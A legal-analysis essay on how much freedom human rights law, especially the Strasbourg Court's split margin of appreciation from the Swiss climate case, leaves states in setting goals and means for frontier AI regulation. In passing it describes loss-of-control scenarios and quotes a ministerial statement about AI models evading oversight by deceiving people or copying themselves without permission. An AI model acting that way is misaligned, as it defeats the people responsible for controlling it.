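# How much freedom human rights law leaves states in setting goals and choosing means for frontier AI regulation

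## The European Convention, the margin of appreciation and frontier AI

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty that requires the 46 member states of the Council of Europe to secure a list of basic rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. It came into force in 1953. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a member state has broken the treaty, and its judgments bind that state. The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, so the United Kingdom remained a party to the Convention when it left the Union.

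Article 2 of the Convention protects life. Article 8 protects private and family life and the home, and the Court has extended it to cover serious pollution. Neither article mentions technology, and no known judgment of the Court addresses catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. Anyone who asks what the Convention requires of a government facing such a risk has to reason by analogy from cases about a rubbish tip, a mudslide, an industrial plant and, since the KlimaSeniorinnen judgment of April 2024, climate change.

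### The duty to protect life from dangerous activities

Human rights limit what a state may do to people. The European Court of Human Rights also derives positive obligations from them, which are duties to act to protect a right, including against private parties. The Grand Chamber, the Court's seventeen-judge panel for its most important cases, decided a leading case on dangerous activities, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, on 30 November 2004.

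The applicant lived with his family in a slum beside the Ümraniye municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. The tip had opened in the early 1970s in breach of technical standards. In May 1991 experts reported to a local court that the decomposing waste could cause a methane explosion and that the site had no means of preventing one. Istanbul City Council tried to have the report set aside. It also opposed a recommendation from the Prime Minister's Environment Office to bring the tip up to standard and, in 1992, the Ümraniye mayor's attempt to have a court close the tip temporarily. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and nine of the applicant's relatives died.

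The Court held that Article 2 obliges states to take appropriate steps to safeguard life in "any activity, whether public or not", and especially in industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. A state's primary duty is to set up laws and an administration that deter threats to life. For dangerous activities, the rules must suit the particular activity and, above all, the level of potential risk to human lives. They must govern licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, compel everyone involved to take practical protective measures, and include procedures for finding faults in the process and mistakes by the people in charge. The Court particularly emphasized the public's right to information. Turkey had failed in several of these respects, and since its authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the people living near the tip, they also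 had a duty to take whatever operational measures would avert it. The Court found a separate violation because the Turkish courts later gave two mayors only suspended fines of about 9.70 euros for negligence and never addressed their responsibility for the deaths.

The words "whether public or not" matter for AI because private companies build the leading models. A lawyer could argue that developing such a model is a dangerous activity in the Court's sense, and that the state must therefore license and supervise it. But the analogy has a serious weakness, because experts agree on nothing as definite about how an AI disaster would happen, whom it would harm or how to prevent it. In Ümraniye, an expert report had described the mechanism two years before the disaster, everyone could see who lived next to the tip, and known equipment could have vented the gas.

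### The margin of appreciation

The margin of appreciation is the freedom the Court leaves a state to decide how to meet its Convention duties. The Court reviews a state's choices less closely when the margin is wider. The judges developed the doctrine in their case law, and the states later endorsed it. It has been in the Convention's preamble since August 2021, when an amending treaty, Protocol No. 15, took effect.

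The same protocol gives the main reason for the margin, which is subsidiarity. National authorities have the primary responsibility for securing Convention rights, and the Court supervises them. Parliaments also answer to voters, and national officials usually know local conditions better than judges in Strasbourg. Politically, too, states would probably not put up for long with an international court that rewrote their policies. But the margin does not make states immune from review, and in *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976) the Court said that it "goes hand in hand with a European supervision".

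A handful of considerations usually settle its width:

- European consensus, the degree of agreement among Convention states in law or commitments, narrows the margin, and disagreement widens it.
- Questions of social, economic or technical policy widen it.
- A need to balance competing rights, or private against public interests, widens it.
- It narrows where an important part of a person's existence or identity is at stake.
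- It narrows where a measure falls on a group with a history of discrimination.
- Serious faults in the national decision-making process count against the state.

Catastrophic AI risk involves several of these factors. It threatens life, which is a reason for strict review, but it is also an unsettled technical subject on which governments disagree.

A state can lose even when its margin of appreciation is wide. In *Öneryıldız* the Court accepted that it should not impose its own view of the best policy for Istanbul, that states have a wide margin in difficult social and technical matters, and that it must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. Turkey still lost, because the authorities had the power to install a gas-extraction system, the cost would not have been excessive, and Turkish regulations already called for one. Those regulations let the judges measure the city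 council against a standard that Turkey had set for itself. Where a state has set no standard, judges have much less to measure its conduct against.

### Frontier AI and the states that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that such models cause mass death or comparable irreversible harm. This could happen through misuse, for instance if someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, or through loss of control, where a system pursues aims that its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it.

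Some writers concentrate on existential risk, which is narrower. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers human extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The paper separates two technical problems behind this risk. The control problem is how people could keep command of a system more intelligent than they are, and the alignment problem is how to make a system act on the goals people actually have. Scientists have reached no consensus on how likely the worst outcome is. In a 2022 survey cited in the paper, over a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. According to the paper, most experts who give such warnings claim only that nobody can rule the outcome out, not that its probability is high.

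The Convention binds the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and France, the home of Mistral AI. It does not bind the United States or China, where companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek build most of the leading models. Google DeepMind also belongs to an American parent company, and Mistral's models have generally trailed the very best, so the states directly bound by the Convention host only a small part of the industry. The Convention can still matter for models built elsewhere, because Article 2 protects people within a state's jurisdiction, and a British or French government can regulate the domestic sale and use of a model that a company trained in California. Whether the Court would ever fault a government for failing to do so is an open question.

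### The UN Human Rights Committee

The United States, like the United Kingdom and France, is a party to another treaty that protects life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors how states carry out the Covenant. The Committee's guidance on the right to life, *General comment No. 36*, calls it "the supreme right from which no derogation is permitted".

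The UN Human Rights Committee has been reluctant to use the margin of appreciation. McGoldrick (2016), who thinks it should adopt the doctrine, calls its refusal one of the great intellectual mysteries of international human rights law. The refusal is clearest in the Committee's work on freedom of expression. O'Flaherty (2010), in *Draft general comment No. 34*, which he prepared for the Committee, wrote that the necessity of a restriction on speech "is not to be applied by reference to a margin of appreciation". Under the draft, the Committee would judge necessity itself, and the state would have to show precisely what threat it was responding to. The draft preceded the adopted guidance, the Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011). However, the draft dealt with states that restrict a right, while a state that leaves AI unregulated is accused of failing to protect one.

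The Committee has not been demanding where life is at risk, even though it does without the doctrine. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), Torres Strait islanders complained that Australia had done too little about climate change. The majority found no violation of the right to life because it could not conclude that Australia's measures were so inadequate as to threaten the islanders' lives directly (Wadud, 2024). Three members disagreed. They thought a reasonably foreseeable threat was enough, and they found one on evidence that included government research predicting that the islands would become uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. Wadud concludes that the Committee's broad statements about life and climate have been largely rhetorical.

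### Does the right to life oblige states to regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues argue that it does, and that the obligation already exists in international law. They start from the size of the possible harm and the likelihood that people would get only one chance to avoid it, since nobody may be able to regain control of a superintelligent system once it has escaped.

Druzin and colleagues then turn to the precautionary principle. Its best-known version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, provides that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Governments wrote it for the environment, but they argue that treaties and courts have since extended it to public health, food safety and chemicals, and that it is now a general principle of international law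 which covers AI as well. Other lawyers disagree, as the article's own footnotes show. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment.

AI companies owe no direct duties under international human rights law, so the human rights argument has to rely on the state's positive obligation to protect life. That obligation applies to threats to life whatever their source, including a machine. The Strasbourg Court applied it to a natural disaster, for example, in *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008).

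Uncertainty makes it difficult to apply the duty to protect life to frontier AI. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the Court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the life of particular people. Nobody can show such a risk for an AI catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues argue that this test suits cases where someone has targeted individuals, and that human rights bodies require less where a danger threatens society at large. The Human Rights Committee refers to reasonably foreseeable threats and accepts that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2017 that states must act with precaution against serious and irreversible environmental damage. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the Strasbourg Court also drew on the precautionary principle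 when it found that Romania had failed to assess industrial risks seriously and to inform the public. Druzin and colleagues infer that the duty necessarily includes precaution wherever a threat to life is grave, large in scale and uncertain.

These authorities do not fully support the conclusion. *Tătar* was decided under Article 8, which protects private and family life, rather than under the right to life. The professors cite *Billy* to show that a threat may lie 10 or 15 years off, but the islanders' right-to-life claim failed. Nearly all the explicit endorsements of precaution concern the environment. The professors also classify AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute, whereas the danger of methane in a rubbish tip was not in doubt.

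Another objection is that the precautionary principle permits states to act but does not oblige them to. On this weaker reading, a state may regulate before a risk is proven, and can defend itself if a trading partner complains, but breaks no rule by waiting. James Crawford's textbook on international law describes precautionary regulation in these terms, as "justified". The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has similarly allowed governments to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. Druzin and colleagues respond by pointing to a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining. In it, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied precaution to the general duty of diligence, and held that the duty applies once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues concede that a much stronger version of the principle,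 under which developers would have to prove their products safe before selling them, lacks sufficient international support.

Whether precaution requires or only permits states to act may matter less under the Convention than it seems to. A positive obligation is already a duty, so the Strasbourg Court could find that a state had one without first settling the status of precaution in general international law. Precaution would then affect how much evidence a claimant must present before the duty arises.

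If the duty does arise, Druzin and colleagues say that the state must keep assessing the risks and maintain a legislative and administrative framework, including the licensing and supervision familiar from the dangerous-activity cases. They leave the choice of means otherwise to the state's margin of appreciation. They treat the form of regulation as outside the scope of their article and invite others to work on it. They also do not settle what level of safety is sufficient. At one point they suggest that regulators should not authorise any AI product until its potential harms are fully understood. That would be an extremely strict standard, and it rests on the same shift in the burden of proof that they admit most states have not accepted.

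Stoyanova's (2025) criticism of the Court's climate case law, in *In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations*, also applies to AI. It is easy to agree that a state has a positive obligation in the abstract, but much harder to say what the state should have done. A government could accept the whole argument about AI, pass a statute that requires little and announce that it had complied. To test that claim, a court would have to examine both the protective goal (the level or kind of protection the state has committed itself to reach) and the means (the laws, policies and operational choices by which it tries to get there). How strictly would it review each?

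## How the Strasbourg court divided the margin in the Swiss climate case

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (9 April 2024), the Court held that states have a reduced margin of appreciation in committing to combat climate change and setting their aims, but a wide margin in choosing the means. The Grand Chamber found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the Convention. This was the first time the Court had found a violation because a state did too little to limit climate change (Wewerinke-Singh 2025, *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*).

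The applicant was an association of more than 2,000 Swiss women with an average age of 73. It argued that Switzerland was cutting its greenhouse gas emissions too slowly to protect its members from heatwaves, which raise death rates, particularly among older women. The association first petitioned the Swiss government in November 2016. After two Swiss courts declined to examine the substance of the complaint, it went to Strasbourg in November 2020. Four members also applied in their own names. The Court rejected their complaints because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough, but it let the association act on its members' behalf.

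### Article 8 and the right to life

The association relied on both Article 2 and Article 8, but the Court decided the case under Article 8 alone. It interpreted that article as entitling people to effective state protection when climate change seriously threatens their lives, health or quality of life. Article 2 would have required a "real and imminent" risk to life. The Court explained that in a climate case this means a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is reasonably close to the applicant, including in time. It thought it "more questionable" whether Switzerland's failings had consequences serious enough to meet that test, and the judges unanimously left the question open.

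The Court set out the two-part margin in a case about private life, under Article 8. A lawyer who wanted to use it against a government over catastrophic AI risk would probably rely on Article 2, and would be asking the Court to extend the margin to that article. The extension may be a small one, because the Court said that its principles under the two articles are to a very large extent similar, and it presented its approach to climate change as one for both. But the lawyer would first have to show that the risk is real and imminent enough for Article 2 to apply at all, which would be harder.

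### One wide margin becomes two

Before 2024 the Court gave states a single, wide margin in environmental policy. Paragraph 538 of the judgment summarises the older rules. The choice of means is in principle for the state, and a state that fails to apply one measure in its own law may still meet its duty by another. The Court asks whether the authorities acted with due diligence and considered all the competing interests. It does not impose its own policy, a limit it had already accepted in *Öneryıldız*. In practice much of this review concerned procedure, such as whether the government had commissioned proper studies, published them and listened to the people affected.

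One of the main authorities for the wide margin is *Hatton v. the United Kingdom* (2003), about night flights at Heathrow. The Grand Chamber said that national policy-makers should have special weight on general policy questions where people in a democracy may reasonably differ. It did not distinguish between a policy's aim and the measures that serve it, so a government had roughly as much freedom in deciding how much noise or pollution people must put up with as in deciding how to control it.

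In paragraph 540 the Court said that it had to adapt these rules. Its earlier cases, unlike this one, concerned isolated sources of harm, such as a single airport or factory. In paragraph 542 it gave its reasons for treating climate change more strictly. There was scientific evidence that climate change affects Convention rights, that action is urgent and that the damage is severe and may become irreversible. Scientists, politicians and courts had all recognised the link with human rights. Emissions cause harm across borders, and states had for several decades done too little about risks that were already apparent. The Court concluded that climate protection should carry "considerable weight" when a state balances it against other interests.

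Governments must give climate protection "considerable weight" when they balance it against other interests, such as energy prices. How closely judges will review that balance is a separate question, which the Court addressed in paragraph 543. It began from the principle that states must have "a certain margin of appreciation" and then divided that margin. States have a reduced margin over their commitment to the necessity of combating climate change and over "the setting of the requisite aims and objectives". They have a wide margin over the choice of means, including operational choices and policies, in the light of their priorities and resources.

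The Court gave two grounds for the reduced margin: the nature and gravity of the threat, and a general consensus about what was at stake. It tied that consensus to overall targets for cutting emissions and to the states' "accepted commitments to achieve carbon neutrality". (Carbon neutrality, or net zero, means removing as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as is still emitted.) The Court did not say whether either ground would have been enough alone. An argument for extending the reduced margin to another danger because of its gravity must account for the states' commitments, which were also present in the only case where the Court has applied that margin.

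The consensus was also limited to a type of target that each state had accepted. The states did not have similar climate laws, and they disagreed about how fast to cut emissions and who should bear the cost.

The wide margin on means also depends on targets, because the Court described it as a freedom to choose policies "in order to meet internationally anchored targets and commitments". A state therefore cannot use that freedom to excuse the lack of a target, which was Switzerland's main difficulty.

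### The two layers of the climate goal

In paragraph 546 the Court required states to adopt measures aimed at preventing a rise in global temperature that would cause serious and irreversible harm to human rights. It gave no number, although people often summarise the judgment as holding states to a limit of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. That figure comes from the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which states agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. In paragraph 547 the Court said that the Paris aims must inform national policy but "cannot of themselves suffice as a criterion" for judging whether a particular state has complied with the Convention. Each state has to define its own pathway to carbon neutrality, which depends on the sources and size of its emissions.

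The Court needed a standard it could apply to a single country. Switzerland does not control the planet's temperature, and a judge cannot work out from the 1.5°C limit alone how much Switzerland should have cut its emissions by 2020. Paragraph 548 of the judgment therefore requires each state to reduce its emissions substantially and progressively, with a view to net neutrality "within, in principle, the next three decades". Paragraph 549 adds that states must act immediately, set adequate intermediate targets and put them into binding national law.

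The climate goal therefore had two layers. States shared a global aim of stopping warming before it did irreversible harm. Each state also had a target and deadline for its own emissions, and a court could hold it to them. The consensus in paragraph 543 mostly concerns the national layer, since the Court referred there to emission targets and carbon neutrality and did not mention a temperature.

The 1.5°C figure still had some influence. The Court called it the "currently required" limit when it reviewed older Swiss targets, and the association based its calculations on it. But on the Court's reasoning, whether the world passes 1.5°C does not by itself determine whether Switzerland has violated the Convention.

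Darian Pavli, a judge of the Court, reads the judgment in much the same way in *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). He treats the temperature "red lines" on which scientists agree as the first benchmark and net neutrality by about 2050 as a second, "harder" one. He thinks the second comes close to an obligation of outcome, which requires a state to reach the result and not merely make a reasonable effort. In his view, the Court went somewhat further here than the other international courts that have given opinions on climate change. He also points to the words "in principle", which may leave less developed states some room to ask for more time as long as they are making enough progress.

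Under paragraph 550, the Court will decide whether a state has kept within its margin by asking whether the authorities had due regard to the need to do five things: (1) set a timetable for carbon neutrality, together with a carbon budget or an equivalent measure of future emissions; (2) set intermediate targets and pathways; (3) show evidence that they are meeting the targets; (4) keep the targets up to date on the best available evidence; and (5) act in good time and consistently. The Court looks at these requirements as a whole, so one shortcoming does not necessarily put a state in breach. It also considers whether the government published the relevant information and gave the public a way to be heard.

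### What Switzerland got wrong

The Court examined Swiss law as it stood on 14 February 2024. It went through the targets period by period.

| Period | Target in Swiss law | The Court's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| To 2020 | 20% below 1990 levels | Switzerland missed it, with an average cut of around 11% in 2013–2020 |
| 2021–2024 | A further 1.5% a year, relative to 1990 | Parliament filled a gap, but left the years after 2024 unregulated |
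| 2025–2030 | None | A failure to set the necessary goals |
| 2031–2050 | An average of at least 64% below 1990 levels in 2031–2040, 75% by 2040 and net zero by 2050 | Significant progress, but the law left the concrete measures for later |

Switzerland's target for 2020 was weak by its own government's assessment. In 2009 the government had found that industrialised countries needed to cut their emissions by 25–40% by 2020 to keep warming to between 2 and 2.4°C, and that a pathway based on a 20% cut would not be enough in the long term. Switzerland then failed to achieve even the 20% cut. As in *Öneryıldız*, the judges could compare the authorities' actions with their own assessment of what was necessary.

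The gap from 2025 to 2030 followed a referendum in June 2021, when Swiss voters rejected a law that would have cut emissions by 50% by 2030. The government, which had proposed the law in 2017, told the Court that voters had objected to the proposed measures and not to the need to fight climate change. The Court replied that states have a wide margin in choosing means, but that however a country organises its legislative process, the vote had left Switzerland without a legal target for the period after 2020. The stopgap law that parliament passed in December 2021 ran only until 2024.

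In paragraph 562 the Court described these gaps as a failure to devise a framework "setting the requisite objectives and goals". It treated the referendum as a matter of means and the missing target as a matter of goals. The two are hard to separate here, because the law that voters rejected contained both the 2030 target and the measures for reaching it. The Court did not have to resolve this, since the government itself had presented the vote as one about means. If a government in another case said that its voters had rejected the goal, the reduced margin would conflict much more directly with a democratic decision.

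In December 2021, Switzerland promised under the Paris Agreement to cut its emissions by at least 50% by 2030. This promise to other states was not enough, because the Court required targets in binding national law. The Climate Act of 2022 said the government would propose concrete measures "in good time", but the Court did not consider that enough either. Given the urgency, it had difficulty accepting that a mere commitment to act later could protect anyone effectively.

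The Court found Switzerland in breach because of gaps in its legal framework, its failure to quantify limits on national emissions, its missed target for 2020 and its failure to act in good time (paragraph 573). It did not base the breach on a particular target being too low, and it declined to settle the dispute over studies that criticised Swiss policy as inadequate. In this case, strict review of goals therefore meant checking that Switzerland had a goal for every period, expressed in numbers and set in law. It is still unclear how the Court would treat a complete but unambitious set of targets.

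The judgment leaves unclear which margin Switzerland exceeded. The judges wrote only that it had exceeded "its margin of appreciation". The Registry, the Court's administrative office, wrote in its summary that Switzerland had exceeded its wide margin, but the summary does not bind the Court. The finding in paragraph 562 about objectives and goals suggests that the reduced margin applied, at least to the targets Switzerland had not set. The missed target for 2020 looks more like a failure of means.

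The Court referred to the "differentiated margin of appreciation" and left the Swiss authorities to choose the specific measures for putting matters right. They do so under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, the body of government representatives that oversees how states carry out judgments.

### Is a carbon budget a goal or a means?

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that the world, or one country, can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. Switzerland had never set one. Its government argued that no established method existed for calculating a single country's budget and that its climate policy served a similar purpose. The association estimated that, if every person in the world had an equal right to emit from 2020 onwards, Switzerland had 0.44 billion tonnes left for a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. By its estimate, Switzerland would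 use this up by around 2034, even with emissions cuts of 34% by 2030 and 75% by 2040.

The Court noted that Switzerland was allowing itself more than an equal share of emissions. It also found the German Constitutional Court's reasoning convincing when that court rejected the argument that nobody can determine a national carbon budget. It was not persuaded that a state could have an effective framework without quantifying its emission limits, "through a carbon budget or otherwise".

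It is unclear whether a state has a reduced or a wide margin in setting a carbon budget. The budget appears in the first of the five requirements in paragraph 550, and in paragraph 562 the Court treated the first two requirements as matters of objectives and goals. But in paragraph 572 it acknowledged that the "measures and methods" that determine the details of climate policy fall within the wide margin, and in the same sentence it criticised Switzerland for not attempting to quantify a budget.

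Two days after the judgment, Hilson (2024), in *The meaning of carbon budget within a wide margin of appreciation*, singled out the passages on carbon budgets as the most ambiguous and potentially contentious part of the ruling. He thought most of the ruling unexceptional but found this part surprising. The passages leave unclear whether a budget is a means or a goal. A state may choose any reasonable way of quantifying its emissions if a budget is a means, but if it is a goal, judges may look closely at whether the state has one and perhaps at how large it is.

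*Quantifying Fair Share Carbon Budgets* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), a reply to Hilson, treats the carbon budget as a matter of goals rather than means. On this view each state must quantify its fair share of the global budget for 1.5°C and has only a reduced margin in doing so, although people will disagree about what is fair. In *KlimaSeniorinnen Judgment* (2025), Cordelia Bähr, a lawyer for the association, also reads the judgment as imposing a duty to quantify a fair share. Such a duty could be very demanding. The reply to Hilson mentions that the European Union's independent climate advisers considered several principles of fairness and concluded that under many of them the Union had already used up its share.

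The judgment supports part of this argument. The Court treated Switzerland's failure to quantify its goal as serious, and it is difficult to see how a state could set an emissions goal without numbers. But the Court more than once used the words "or otherwise", which leave the method open. It mentioned equity between states and found the association's figures worth noting, but it did not adopt a formula for fair shares or tell Switzerland how large its emissions budget was. The most natural reading is that a state has little freedom over whether to quantify its goal and considerably more over how to do it.

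That reading does not make the duty easy to carry out. Bluwstein (2026), in *The Trouble with Carbon Budgets, Offsets and Removals in Climate Litigation*, argues that the Court created an "implementation paradox". The Court endorsed a national carbon budget and counted emissions from imported goods towards a state's responsibility, but it avoided the disputed question of how far a country may rely on paying for cuts abroad or removing carbon from the air. Pavli is less troubled. He thinks the requirement reflects the scientific fact that the world has a limited carbon budget, which somebody has to convert into national or regional budgets for the arithmetic to work.

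### Judge Eicke's dissent

Tim Eicke, the judge elected in respect of the United Kingdom, cast the only vote against the finding under Article 8. In his separate opinion he accepted the science and urgency of climate change. He disagreed with the majority about what a human rights court could do, and thought they had created a new right with no basis in the Convention.

He called the reduced margin a clear break with the Court's traditional approach to difficult social and technical questions. The Court had developed that approach in cases about much simpler problems than climate change, such as aircraft noise. He reasoned that the greater complexity of climate policy could hardly be a reason to defer less to governments than in those cases. He considered the gravity of the threat and the consensus on carbon neutrality "wholly inadequate" to justify the change.

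Eicke also questioned whether the majority could rely so heavily on international climate law. The earlier Kyoto Protocol had imposed specific cuts on some states. The Paris Agreement deliberately abandoned that model. It relies on trust between states and lets each one determine its own contribution, in line with its circumstances and abilities. Eicke found this difficult to reconcile with the Court's main job of enforcing one minimum standard that applies equally to all.

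He also doubted that the Court was equipped to examine whether states keep their targets up to date on the best available evidence, as it now proposes to do. He pointed out that a team of 21 specialists had reviewed one of Switzerland's annual emissions submissions to the United Nations, and that another Swiss climate report ran to 297 pages. The Court has no comparable team. He warned that litigation would distract governments from acting. On the referendum, he wrote that the Court needed to take great care not to appear to treat a democratic vote as a ground for finding a violation. He thought the majority had "tried to run before it could walk", and would have found only a violation of the right of access to a court, which the judges found unanimously, and "at a push" a procedural violation of Article 8.

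Wewerinke-Singh, who had intervened in the case as a third party, replies that the Court was more restrained than this suggests, because it did not dictate an emissions target. She contrasts it with the Dutch Supreme Court, which in *Urgenda* (2019) upheld an order to the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% by 2020. In *Courts and climate change* (2026), Síofra O'Leary, who presided over the Grand Chamber, writes that critics of the courts often misunderstand or misrepresent what judges have done and ignore the limits judges have placed on themselves. In the national climate cases she surveys, every court recognised that governments and parliaments must have considerable leeway in deciding how to tackle climate change.

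These replies work well for the means but are less complete on goals. The Court set no percentage for Switzerland, but it did require every state to aim for net neutrality within about three decades. Pavli describes this as close to an obligation of outcome, which makes it sound like a goal that judges can enforce. The majority's best defence is that the states had already accepted carbon neutrality as a goal, and Switzerland had written the 2050 date into its own legislation.

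The underlying disagreement was whether a court may judge states by promises they made voluntarily. Eicke thought the states had deliberately chosen a voluntary system and that the Court should respect that choice. The majority thought that once states had agreed on what was necessary to protect people, they had little room to claim that human rights required less. Much of what governments have promised each other about AI is also voluntary, so the same argument would arise there.

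### The two-part margin since 2024

The Court has examined a state's climate conduct in any depth in only one judgment since then. In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), two environmental organisations complained about ten licences Norway granted in 2016 to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. The case concerned Norway's procedures, mainly the duty to assess a project's climate effects before authorising it. A Chamber of seven judges found no violation of Article 8 and again did not examine Article 2. The judgment became final on 28 January 2026.

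The Chamber summarised the law in paragraphs 314 to 316, repeating that climate protection should carry considerable weight and that states have a wide margin in choosing the means of implementing their climate obligations. It did not repeat that states have a reduced margin in setting their aims, although the paragraph of KlimaSeniorinnen it cited for the wide margin contains both margins.

The facts of the case explain this omission more simply than the retreat a government lawyer might allege. Nobody disputed that Norway had joined the international climate agreements and passed laws "setting the requisite objectives and goals". The Chamber noted this in paragraph 325, compared it with the Grand Chamber's finding that Switzerland lacked such goals, and moved on to Norway's procedures. It had no reason to discuss how strictly to review the setting of goals, and a Chamber would not normally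 abandon a recent Grand Chamber ruling without saying so. Still, the judgment confirms only the wide margin for choosing means. It assumes that the goals are in place, so it does not newly endorse the reduced margin for setting them.

The Court confirmed the wide margin in choosing means in *Fliegenschnee*, a case against Austria. Pavli reports that a Chamber concluded that the Convention gives nobody a right to a particular set of measures, such as a ban on the sale of fossil fuels. He explains the result by the distinction between goals and means. The Court is mainly concerned with a country's overall progress in reducing emissions, and the state has a considerable margin in deciding which sacrifices and reductions to make.

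Pavli's June 2026 article does not use the label "reduced margin" either. He describes instead what a state must achieve. He was writing in his own name, so the article does not bind the Court, but it is good evidence that at least one of its judges still regards the goals as firm.

The Court also appears to treat *KlimaSeniorinnen* as a ruling specific to climate change. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), residents and associations complained about toxic waste dumping near Naples. The Court refused to apply its generous rule on associations from *KlimaSeniorinnen*, because it had based that rule on the special features of climate change. It did not decide whether the reduced margin is also limited to climate change.

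For now the reduced margin rests on a single Grand Chamber judgment, which found Switzerland's climate goals inadequate. According to Pavli, by June 2026 the Court had not ruled again on the merits of any country's climate obligations, and disputes about fair shares of the carbon budget had reached national courts but not Strasbourg.

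## Step one: identify the protective goal

A claimant who accuses a government of setting too weak a goal for frontier AI regulation has to tell the court what goal it should have set. In the Swiss climate case, the judges could point to a goal with two layers, a shared aim of stopping dangerous warming and a national path to net zero emissions. Governments have no comparable goal for AI. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging them to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

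### Four tests from the climate case

The European Court of Human Rights has never explained how to recognise a protective goal outside climate change. But its reasons in KlimaSeniorinnen for holding states to carbon neutrality suggest four tests for other possible protective goals.

1. Have states accepted the goal? The Court relied on their "accepted commitments" (paragraph 543) and on the climate treaties they had joined (paragraph 546).
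2. Does evidence tie the goal to harm to people? The duty to cut emissions followed from the "causal relationship" between climate change and Convention rights (paragraph 545). The Court found the evidence from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, "cogent".
3. Can a state turn the goal into a national target with dates? The global temperature aims were too general to judge one country by, so the Court required a national timetable with intermediate targets (paragraphs 547 to 550).
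4. Can anyone check compliance? The Court expects a state to produce evidence that it is meeting its targets (paragraph 550(c)).

The Court did not present these points as tests, and no known judgment applies them to AI. The Court treated the evidence of harm and states' acceptance of the goal as reasons to give governments less freedom. It used the targets and the emissions data to assess Switzerland's performance, finding, for example, that the country had missed its own target for 2020.

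A government lawyer would object that the third test copies the climate case too closely, because there is no unit for measuring loss of human control as there is for emissions. The judgment gives this objection some support, since the Court said in paragraph 547 that a state's rules have to fit the particular problem and its dangers. A court might therefore accept an AI target without a number, as long as a judge could determine on a given date whether the state had met it. Even that would be looser than the climate standard, because paragraph 550 allows a state to do without a carbon budget only if it quantifies its future emissions in an equivalent way.

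Five kinds of goal are plausible candidates for AI. None of them passes all four tests.

| Candidate goal | Accepted by states? | Evidence of harm to people? | National target with dates? | Can anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent loss of control and mass-casualty misuse | Yes, mostly in non-binding statements | Partly | No | Only once prevention has failed |
| Ceiling on the probability of catastrophe | No | Partly | Possible on paper | No, because estimates differ too much |
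| Red lines | Not for catastrophic risk | Strong for some lines, weaker for others | Possible | Partly |
| Thresholds written by developers | The procedure, but not the levels | Partly | No | Partly, company by company |
| Risk reduced as far as reasonably practicable | In British safety law, but not as a shared goal for AI | Partly | No | Case by case, where good practice exists |

### Preventing loss of control and mass-casualty misuse

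The most obvious goal a state could commit itself to is an outcome, such as keeping frontier AI under human control and preventing anyone from using it to kill on a large scale.

Governments have come close to saying this several times. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Ten of the 28 were parties to the Convention. At the next summit, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries described the danger more precisely. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance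 by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. It also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such models.

A claimant would rely heavily on that last phrase, because in KlimaSeniorinnen the reduced margin covers a state's "commitment to the necessity of combating climate change", and the Seoul wording is very similar. The ministers also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international human rights law. But this was a political statement rather than a treaty, and the ministers asked for more empirical data about the risks in the same sentence in which they acknowledged the necessity of prevention.

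European states have also accepted binding rules, but in vaguer terms. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It obliges parties to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI, but complain that it does not specifically address existential risk. The convention's drafters said they had "purposefully drafted" its principles "at a high level of generality". A state could comply with it in many ways, and a claimant would struggle to show that it requires any particular level of protection.

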